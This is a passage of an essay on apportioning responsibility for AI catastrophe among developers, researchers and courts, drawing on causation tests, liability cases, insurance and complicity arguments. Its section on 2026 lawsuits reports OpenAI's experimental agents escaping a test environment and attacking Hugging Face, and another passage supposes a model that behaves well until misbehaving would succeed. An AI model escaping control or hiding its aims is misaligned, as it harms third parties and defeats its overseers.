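Nefsky thinks it is often a mistake to look for a contribution that makes the difference. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) considers a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton. She may see her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, even though she doesn't think of it as changing the result. Nefsky argues that she is getting something importantly right.

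On this view, an act can help bring about an outcome without determining whether it happens. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, describes such help as a causal contribution that isn't superfluous. Nefsky's test is roughly whether the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people contribute. In the Drops of Water case, a pint helps if the thirsty men might still go without relief partly because too few people pour. This would be true even if Barnett were wrong and no single drop ever relieved anyone's thirst. By the same test, automating one more office could help bring about gradual disempowerment if people might still avoid it by automating less.

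Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that pointing to someone's part in a group effort can't replace the idea that her own contribution can help. If she doubts that her pint of water will do the thirsty men any good, telling her that she would be doing her part in a rescue doesn't answer the doubt, because she can't see how adding something useless counts as doing her part. And if pouring counts only because it expresses concern for the men, she could keep her water and hold up a supportive banner instead.

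Asker replies that the helping account fails to meet Nefsky's own conditions for a solution. *What is the point of helping?* argues that the account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky identifies. It is also unclear how much helping should count. A developer can weigh 100 expected deaths against the downsides of holding back, but it can't make that comparison if it knows only that publishing would help to cause a catastrophe. Where someone can estimate the chance of making a difference, even roughly, that estimate seems a better guide.

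Nefsky's test also gives the fifth developer no reason to hold back in the first row of the table. If four developers will certainly publish, withholding a fifth model can't prevent the million deaths, so the fifth developer doesn't help to cause them. An objection to the fifth release has to rest on something other than whether it makes a difference or helps to cause the deaths. One candidate is Petersson's point about the two gunmen, that an act which would have killed by itself counts against the person who does it even when someone else's act would also have killed.

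## Apportioning responsibility among many contributors

Suppose all five developers publish their dangerous models, and an attacker uses one of them to kill a million people. The survivors will want to know who caused the deaths, who is to blame, who has to pay and who should put things right. The answers to these four questions can differ, as a smaller hypothetical accident shows.

An AI system that runs a city's water supply opens the wrong valves and floods a district. The firm that tested the system had faked the results. The developer believed them, and the water company installed the system as instructed. A rival developer knowingly bought the same fake tests for its own system, which hasn't failed.

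| Party | Caused the flood? | To blame? | Legally liable? | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | In part | Yes, the most | Yes, but it has no money | Can't do much |
| Developer | In part | Hardly | Yes, where makers answer for defects without fault | Fix the system |
| Water company | In part | No | Probably not | Restore the supply |
| Rival developer | No | Yes, for recklessness | No | None for this flood |

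The developer pays for a flood it had little chance of preventing, while the rival, which behaved worse, pays nothing. The difference is partly luck, but it is also partly deliberate, because lawmakers often put the cost on whoever can best bear it or best prevent the next accident.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government. He observed that so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether the official's act or omission was a cause and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. The alternatives are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, even if that person knew nothing, or to blame the whole organisation, which leaves no individual answerable.

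This requires a test for causes. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the act, but by that test neither of Parfit's two gunmen killed the victim, since either bullet alone would have been enough. A better test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed this idea in 1959, and Richard Wright later named it the NESS test. X's bullet passes because, even leaving out Y's bullet, the actual conditions were sufficient to kill the victim, and they would not have been without X's. Y's bullet passes for the same reason.

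The test also applies to pollution. Suppose five factories each tip one barrel of waste into a river, and three barrels are enough to kill the fish. The fish would still have died if any one factory had not dumped its barrel, but each factory is a necessary element of a set of three that is enough to kill them.

### Dividing causation into degrees

The NESS test determines only whether someone was a cause. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argue that one can also say how much of a cause each person was, roughly by counting how often that person passes the test and comparing the count with everyone else's.

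The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a related measure in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join.

When any one of three developers is enough to cause a disaster and all three go ahead, each one's marginal effect given the other two is zero, so the marginal effects sum to zero. The Shapley value instead averages each developer's effect over the six orders in which the three could arrive. In every order, the first to arrive makes the disaster certain and the others add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley share is one third, and the three shares sum to the whole disaster.

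In the earlier example of three very dangerous developers, each developer's Shapley share is 29.76 percentage points, compared with a marginal risk of 2.88 points. The three shares add up to the whole risk.

When the contributors are unequal, the choice of measure matters more. Suppose A alone can cause the disaster, B and C can cause it only together, and all three act. The sets that suffice are A alone, A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three.

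| Developer | Effect given the other two | Shapley share | Share of NESS passes, all five sets | Share of NESS passes, only sets with nobody to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Shapley proved that only his formula meets a short list of conditions, such as treating identical contributors alike and giving nothing to anyone who never adds anything. But the proof justifies using the formula only if we accept those conditions, and they are about fair division, which may have little to do with guilt.

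### Why a share is not a measure of blame

One difficulty with using Shapley shares to assign blame is deciding whom to include. In the earlier example of three developers who would each suffice, each developer's share is one third. If we add a chip maker whose processors all three needed, the chip maker's share is three quarters and each developer's falls to one twelfth. But nobody would think the developers less guilty because the calculation now includes the chip maker.

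The formula also ignores what people knew and intended. A developer that hid a danger gets the same share of responsibility as one whose own engineers deceived it, if both developers' models were equally harmful.

Shares of blame don't have to add up to the whole, as Shapley shares do. If twenty people each knowingly give a man a fatal dose of poison, it is absurd to assign each of them only one twentieth of the guilt. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point in 1974 when he denied that responsibility is a bucket that empties as one hands it out. Dividing blame this way would also let any developer reduce its guilt by finding more accomplices.

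A share is also not a guide to action. The fifth rescuer in Parfit's mine has a Shapley share of twenty lives, so choosing what to do by share would repeat the first mistake Parfit describes.

It makes more sense for splitting a bill, where the shares do have to add up to the total. Even there, a court might adjust the shares for carelessness, as courts often do when dividing damages between wrongdoers.

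### How courts split the bill

Under joint and several liability, a victim of an indivisible harm can collect full damages from any of the wrongdoers, who may then try to recover the others' shares. The victim gets paid even if some of the wrongdoers are bankrupt, but a wealthy company that contributed little to the harm may end up paying for everyone.

The victim normally has to prove that each defendant helped cause the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show which of them had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't.

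That solution looks less fair with 200 suspects. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for the cancer she later developed. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that she could sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. Over many such cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it did. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and made companies pay their share even if they could prove that they hadn't made the pills in question.

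English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same men to asbestos, and no doctor could say whose fibres had started the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords ruled that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many of the employers had since gone out of business, so families stood to lose much of their compensation. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within three months.

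The proportional rule still applies to some other diseases. In 2016 the Court of Appeal used it in the case of a man who had died of lung cancer. The six employers his family sued accounted for 35.2 per cent of his exposure, and they paid that percentage of the damages.

Suppose an AI agent destroys records worth $100 million, and nobody can tell which of three careless companies' models it was running on. The first company, which is now bankrupt, had 60 per cent of the market, the second had 30 and the third had 10. But the third company's model was by far the least safe, so the three companies contributed 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the risk.

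| Rule | Second company owes | Third company owes | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million | $100 million |
| Market share | $30 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Share of the risk | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |

Dividing responsibility by risk gives companies the best incentive to be careful, but a court can do it only if somebody can measure the risk. With asbestos, judges can consider how long and how heavy the exposure was. With AI, they might have to use market share instead, which would favour the most dangerous of the three companies.

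All these rules apply only once somebody has suffered harm. In England, a worker who has breathed in asbestos but stays healthy ordinarily has no claim, and nobody could expect damages for an AI release that carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe but caused no harm.

### The drop in the ocean

A defendant may admit its contribution and argue that it is too small to matter. Courts have considered this defence most fully in climate cases, because almost every emitter can use it.

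In 2003 the EPA refused to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. When several states sued, it replied that limits on American vehicles would not cure their injuries. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) quotes the Court's answer that the agency wrongly assumed that "a small incremental step, because it is incremental" could never help. The Court also called the vehicles' contribution meaningful by any standard. American transport then produced over 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so this was a large contribution. The passage also concerned only whether the states could sue.

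A smaller share of emissions failed that test in 2013, when a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Washington state should regulate five oil refineries. The refineries emitted about 6 per cent of the state's greenhouse gases, and the judges thought the link between those emissions and any local harm was too weak.

The Netherlands emits about half a per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In *Urgenda* (2019), its Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges reasoned that every country has to do its part, and that if a small share were an excuse, most countries could use it. They added that no reduction is negligible, because every tonne emitted uses up some of what the world can still emit.

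Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that could flood his town. He asked the German power company RWE to pay 0.38 per cent of the cost of protection, matching RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025, a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a payment, and that a share of this size was not too small. Lliuya still lost because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1 per cent and considered that too low.

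The court set no de minimis threshold for RWE's contribution, but it set something like one for the total danger. The toy case, with a risk of about 0.6 per cent over thirty years, would presumably fall below that threshold too. A judge might rule differently when the danger is to everyone alive and not to one house.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous opinion on what countries owe one another over climate change. The judges said that a country can be responsible even if many others contributed to the same harm, and that science can estimate how much each emitted. But an injured country must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between its loss and another country's wrongful conduct. A country acts wrongfully when it fails to take due care or to meet some other duty, so its share of emissions doesn't establish wrongdoing. The opinion isn't binding and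 gives no formula for dividing damages.

### The repeal of the American climate finding

In February 2026 the EPA went back to arguing that vehicles contribute too little to climate change to justify regulating their emissions. It repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", which had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger people and that vehicles contribute to the danger, along with all the limits on vehicles that depended on it. Its main reason was that Congress never authorised it to deal with global climate change. But the repeal also relies on the EPA's determination that its limits on vehicles make no material difference to public health and welfare. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, the EPA called the effect of eliminating vehicle emissions "de minimis" and the limits futile.

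Kranz and colleagues report that, in the EPA's modelling, American vehicles account for 7 per cent of the growth in world emissions by 2100, 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise. In 2009 the EPA asked whether the pollution as a whole was dangerous and whether vehicles contributed to it, but it now asks whether one year's emissions from new vehicles are dangerous by themselves. Kranz and colleagues object to this narrowing, which is much like dividing a pipeline into short sections. Twenty-seven sources that each add 0.037°C would together warm the planet by about 1°C.

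The agency could more reasonably argue that a tiny benefit may not justify an enormous cost, but it would then have to weigh the benefit instead of treating it as zero.

Some people who dislike climate regulation doubt that the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding is lawful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), whose author once drafted a brief supporting the EPA's main argument, considers the agency's reasoning unpersuasive because the Supreme Court decided the point in 2007. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in February and 24 states sued in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Harvard EELP adds that both sets of opponents asked the EPA in April to reconsider. Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026) reports that on 5 October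 the D.C. Circuit refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while their case continues. That refusal doesn't settle whether the repeal is lawful.

### From the chip to the user

An AI accident usually involves a chain of companies. Suppose a chip maker sells processors to a developer, which trains a model on them. A software company builds the model into an office assistant, and a customer gives the assistant an instruction that leads it to break into somebody else's network. If the break-in required all four, each passes the NESS test and has a Shapley share of a quarter.

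A court probably wouldn't divide the damages equally. The chip maker would probably owe nothing, since it sold a sound general-purpose part and had no say in the design. The developer might be liable for training or testing the model carelessly, and the software company for switching off a safeguard or using the model for something it wasn't fit for. The customer would be liable for intending the break-in, or perhaps for ignoring an obvious warning. The customer's crime wouldn't necessarily excuse the companies if they should have foreseen it. The four may also have contracts that shift the cost among themselves, but these don't normally bind the victim.

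European rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective model makes a finished product defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer of either one, and the two manufacturers then have to divide it between themselves.

Claimants have already begun to sue AI companies and their investors over harms that other people directly committed. The estate of a woman whose son killed her after months of talking to ChatGPT sued both OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Murder-Suicide Blamed on ChatGPT*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on its service.

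### The loss-of-control lawsuits of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports, but others did.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in late September under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* says the group accuses the company of disabling safeguards during the test and then not supervising the agents closely. As evidence of its own loss, the group cites the staff time and money it spent on the incident.

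Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack. The state later asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about this, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of the 80 cases are confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

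The state wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for such a company. If the court instead counted a violation for every user misled by a false assurance, the sum could be enormous. The total depends partly on what counts as one violation, just as a risk assessment can depend on what counts as one risk.

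KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chooses to sue, but it is a weak defence, because a wrongdoer can't usually escape liability by pointing to others who did the same. It would also be odd to apply the drop-in-the-ocean argument to the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody disputes whose agents carried it out.

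A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and asked for a halt to further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. A court that agreed wouldn't have to divide responsibility among the four companies, since it could order all of them to stop.

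Public nuisance claims have succeeded against several contributors before. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies jointly liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, without requiring proof of whose paint was on which wall. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. But the lead was already in the houses, and a claim about a catastrophe that may never happen would be much harder to win.

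### Harms too large for a court

Economists often defend liability as a way to make companies careful. If a developer has to pay for any harm it causes, it should be willing to spend up to the expected cost of that harm on preventing it. The weakness of this argument, as Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that nobody can pay more than they have.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs less than that. But if the developer has only $500 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $500 million, and it would refuse a $1 billion safeguard worth ten times its price. Joint and several liability doesn't help if the same catastrophe ruins all the defendants. And if everyone dies, nobody is left to sue or pay, so the threat of a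 lawsuit gives a developer no extra reason for caution.

As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that show a company was also risking harm it could not pay for. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an ordinary accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. An extra $1 billion in damages for each ordinary accident would make the company face that cost in advance, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million.

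This would work only for dangers that are likely to cause a smaller, survivable accident first. A model that behaves well until misbehaving would succeed might never cause that accident. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual loss. California's request for an order to change OpenAI's testing avoids some of these difficulties, because a court can make such an order before a catastrophe happens.

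### What insurance can add

Insurance can ensure that money is available after an accident, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers beforehand. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recall that American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Most cover for AI agents is currently "silent", which means that older policies include it without mentioning or pricing it, and insurers have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues still expect that companies could buy explicit cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

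The main obstacle for insurers is that many losses may occur together. An insurer can cover a million houses because they rarely burn on the same day, but Trout and colleagues say that three companies' models underlie over 80 per cent of AI deployments. One flaw could therefore bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Records of past claims also go out of date quickly, so insurers would have to rely more on testing the systems.

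For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned jointly by the leading developers, bonds whose buyers lose their money if a catastrophe happens, special liability rules and government support. American nuclear law already combines some of these. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor must contribute over $150 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. Owners have a reason to watch each other because they would all have to help pay for a careless owner's accident.

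A similar pool of AI developers could pay for a serious cyberattack, and perhaps for a local disaster, but not for the collapse of a civilisation. No insurer will ever pay a claim for human extinction, so insurers have no financial reason to charge for that risk or inspect for it, except where precautions against it also prevent smaller losses.

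## Whether a small share excuses a developer or a researcher

No court or insurer can make a developer pay for human extinction, so much depends on what developers and their staff think they may do. Some of them believe that the total risk is far too high and carry on anyway. They could offer a justification, arguing that carrying on is right in the circumstances, or an excuse, admitting that it is wrong but denying that they are to blame. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction well known in the 1950s. A surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour has a justification, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has an excuse.

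Excuses usually rest on ignorance or on pressure that few people could resist. Ignorance is little use to a company that publishes warnings about its own technology. Pressure may excuse a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, but hardly a senior researcher who could work almost anywhere. So people who defend their work on frontier AI mostly try to justify it. Four defences are common:

| Defence | A developer's version | A researcher's version |
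|---|---|---|
| My share is tiny | Most of the risk comes from other companies and would remain without us | I am one of thousands of employees, and nobody could measure what I add |
| Someone else would do it | A rival will release an equivalent model within months | The company will fill my job with somebody almost as good |
| It is better done by someone careful | Powerful AI is coming anyway, and we will build it more safely than whoever would lead without us | I care more about safety than my replacement would, and I can argue for it inside the company |
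| I can't stop it alone | If we paused, less careful companies would set the pace | Nobody will cancel a model because I resigned |

A researcher who says "I can't stop it alone" has an excuse for the total risk, because nobody is to blame for what they can't prevent. But the researcher can stop working for the industry, so their own contribution needs some other justification.

### What one employee adds

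A frontier developer can't easily call its share negligible. In the toy case, each of the five developers carries a risk of 0.2 per cent over fifty years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that risk amounts to 16 million expected deaths. Almost all of it would disappear if the developer stopped and nobody took its place.

A researcher's share looks much smaller than a developer's. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff runs a 1 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people alive. If that risk is divided equally, each employee's share is 2 in a million, or 16,000 expected deaths.

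That figure doesn't show what would change if one employee left. An equal share assigns the chief executive and the cook 16,000 deaths each. It also treats people who lower the risk as though they raised it. Suppose 1,000 of the staff work on safety, and the risk would be 3 per cent without them and is 1 per cent with them. On average, each of them lowers the risk by 20 in a million and saves 160,000 lives in expectation, but an equal share still assigns each of them 16,000 deaths.

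The difference an employee makes also depends on who would replace them. Suppose an engineer's work on new models adds 2 in a million to the risk, and a replacement would do it 95 per cent as well. The engineer would then remove only 0.1 in a million by leaving, or 800 expected deaths. That is a twentieth of the equal share, but still a great many deaths for one career.

The argument that an engineer's departure matters little because someone else will fill the job ignores where the replacement comes from. If the company hires from a rival, the rival has a vacancy too and may fill it with somebody from a university. The industry has then lost the engineer and gained the person from the university, who may be much less productive than the direct replacement. The departure's effect on the industry is the difference in productivity between the engineer and the person from the university.

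Nobody knows these numbers for a real employee, and counting only the expected deaths leaves out the benefits. If the same company's models saved 200 million lives through better medicine, an equal share would be 40,000 lives.

### Beans and Sunday drives

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the claim that one contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl. The bandits then develop scruples, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit has taken, but all the villagers go hungry again.

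Glover answered that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. He meant this for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, and not for cases like elections, where nothing changes until the votes pass a definite point. His reasoning transfers poorly to a research laboratory, where one engineer's idea may make a dangerous model possible while another's work makes no difference to whether the model is dangerous.

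Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a more lenient conclusion about individual emissions in 2005. He asked whether it would be wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He considered a series of moral principles and found no defensible one that would make the drive wrong. One was that people shouldn't cause harm. Suppose three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. Sinnott-Armstrong accepted that a sixth person who joins in is a cause of the death. But that person intends harm and is doing something unusual, he argued, and neither is true of the Sunday driver.

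By that standard, a researcher at a frontier developer falls somewhere between a person who intends harm and a person who goes for a drive. Hardly anyone in AI intends a catastrophe, but few people could train the world's most capable models, and everyone who does can read the warnings about the risks.

Other philosophers dispute the size of the driver's contribution. John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people. If he is right, a contribution too small to notice can still be serious, and the engineer with an almost perfect replacement adds hundreds of times as much.

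### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with small children who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that if George refuses, the research will continue anyway, and the job will go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

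A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, since his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a theory undermines George's integrity if it requires him to abandon his deepest commitments because of what somebody else would do.

This gives George a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that a chemist without his convictions would be wrong to accept. George's position also differs from that of a safety researcher at an AI company, who hopes to reduce the harm by doing the job well. George would reduce it by working without enthusiasm, which is a poor basis for a career and slightly dishonest towards his employer.

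Glover thought the argument from replacement sometimes succeeds, but that people accept it too easily because they overlook side effects, such as the way one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse. William MacAskill viewed the argument more favourably in 2014. He argued that someone who works in a morally controversial industry and gives away much of the salary may do more good than harm, because another person would usually have filled the job.

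The argument that someone else would do the work anyway depends on how good the replacement would be, and it is least convincing for the most sought-after AI researchers. A company that pays somebody several times the usual salary evidently doesn't think the next candidate is nearly as good.

A developer can be right that a rival would have endangered people just as much, and still be the one that endangered them and kept the profits. Similarly, a pickpocket who sees another thief approaching the same victim may be right that the victim will lose the wallet anyway, but he still owes the money back. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that the risks that call for compensation are those that one party imposes without facing a similar risk in return. Drivers endanger each other about equally, but the eight billion people whom frontier developers endanger pose no comparable threat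 to them.

### Taking part in what a group does

Perhaps a person can be to blame for a harm without making any difference to it. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defends this view in *Complicity* (2000) with the example of the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been about as bad without any one of them. Kutz holds each of them accountable for the destruction because each intentionally played his part in something they did together.

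Kutz's view applies more easily to researchers than to developers. Employees of one company knowingly work on a shared project, whether they train the model or test it, but rival companies have no common plan. Kutz extends his account to people who cause harm together without cooperating, such as drivers who damage the atmosphere, but they are less closely connected than people who share a project.

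The airmen meant to burn the city, however, while AI researchers hope the catastrophe never happens. Together, they risk causing it. If running that risk is wrong, they take part in a wrong even if everything turns out well. Since they have nothing to be complicit in if the risk is acceptable, anybody who accuses a researcher of complicity first needs to argue that the total risk is unacceptable.

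Complicity can also be the better choice. In late 1994, leaders of the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid to their own forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew rather than keep supplying them, while other sections stayed to help the refugees. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that people may sometimes be right to do it anyway. A safety researcher could likewise accept that their job contributes to a wrong and still think it right to do.

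### The careful participant

Someone who lowers the total risk has a much better defence than someone who adds only a little to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this defence unusually frankly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move from the grant-maker to the AI company in late 2025. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks that no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction.

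Carlsmith considers the total risk unacceptable, and he joined Anthropic anyway. His job was to help design the document that describes how the company's Claude models should behave. He argues that frontier companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that this probably outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race. He is less sure of that than he would like. He also thinks he could rightly work at a company that did more harm than good, provided his own work there did good.

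Carlsmith lists several ways the job might distort his judgement. He would own stock that could lose value if he argued for stopping, he would work among people who share many of the same views, and his name might lead others to trust the company too much. He negotiated the freedom to publish on AI without the company's approval, except on his own work there, and planned to keep the stock for now. These precautions seem sensible, though Carlsmith himself has to judge whether they are enough.

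Among developers, the same defence has tended to produce more AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei later left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and approach to safety, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* notes, and in 2021 he and other former executives founded Anthropic. Each new company could sincerely hope to be more careful than the existing ones, but it also gave them another competitor.

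That doesn't refute the defence, because a careful company can change how the others behave. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that its commercial success helps it influence policy. But the essay is mostly critical. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on safety. On present evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic would add to the race and gain very little of the time for safety work that is supposed to justify racing.

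### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories point out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

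Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank (2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). The signatories include Kutz and other prominent moral philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*) attributes the breadth of support to vague wording and notes that Verdon worries mainly about Anthropic using regulation to hold back its rivals. At least one critic of Anthropic, the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert, declined to sign because he found the wording too strong.

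Signatures from people with opposite aims are weak evidence, but some of the charges are easy to check. In February, Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause alone. Mint reports that the company also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, presenting this as a possible advantage over competitors. The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while the company counts its support for California's Senate Bill 53 in its favour.

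The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. But Amodei had already answered similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei pointed to choices such as delaying Anthropic's Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a lot.

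They are evidence that Anthropic takes more care than a purely commercial company would, but they don't refute the charge that it is unsafe, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still impose an unacceptable risk. The signatories don't discuss whether the total risk would fall if Anthropic stopped.

Nate Soares, who also signed, argues more carefully in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure what someone should do if they believe they can build a deadly technology more safely than their competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that task has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

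### Resigning, signing and offering to slow down

That duty also applies to people who say they can't stop AI alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Daily AI Bites that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He may be right about the effects of a lone pause, but a company or an employee can do other things.

Sinnott-Armstrong also concluded that the Sunday driver should campaign for a law against such drives, even while enjoying them. Baylor Johnson had argued in 2003 that when many people overuse a shared resource, one person's restraint achieves too little to be a duty, and each should work for an agreement instead. Marion Hourdequin replied in 2010 that people should do both, because personal restraint keeps their conduct consistent with what they ask of others and can influence those around them. Both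 sides think it is wrong to carry on without working for an agreement, so their disagreement matters less for an AI company than it may seem.

A resignation can do more good by informing people than by withdrawing labour. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned on 8 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on their staff to rethink their work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but didn't call it fake.

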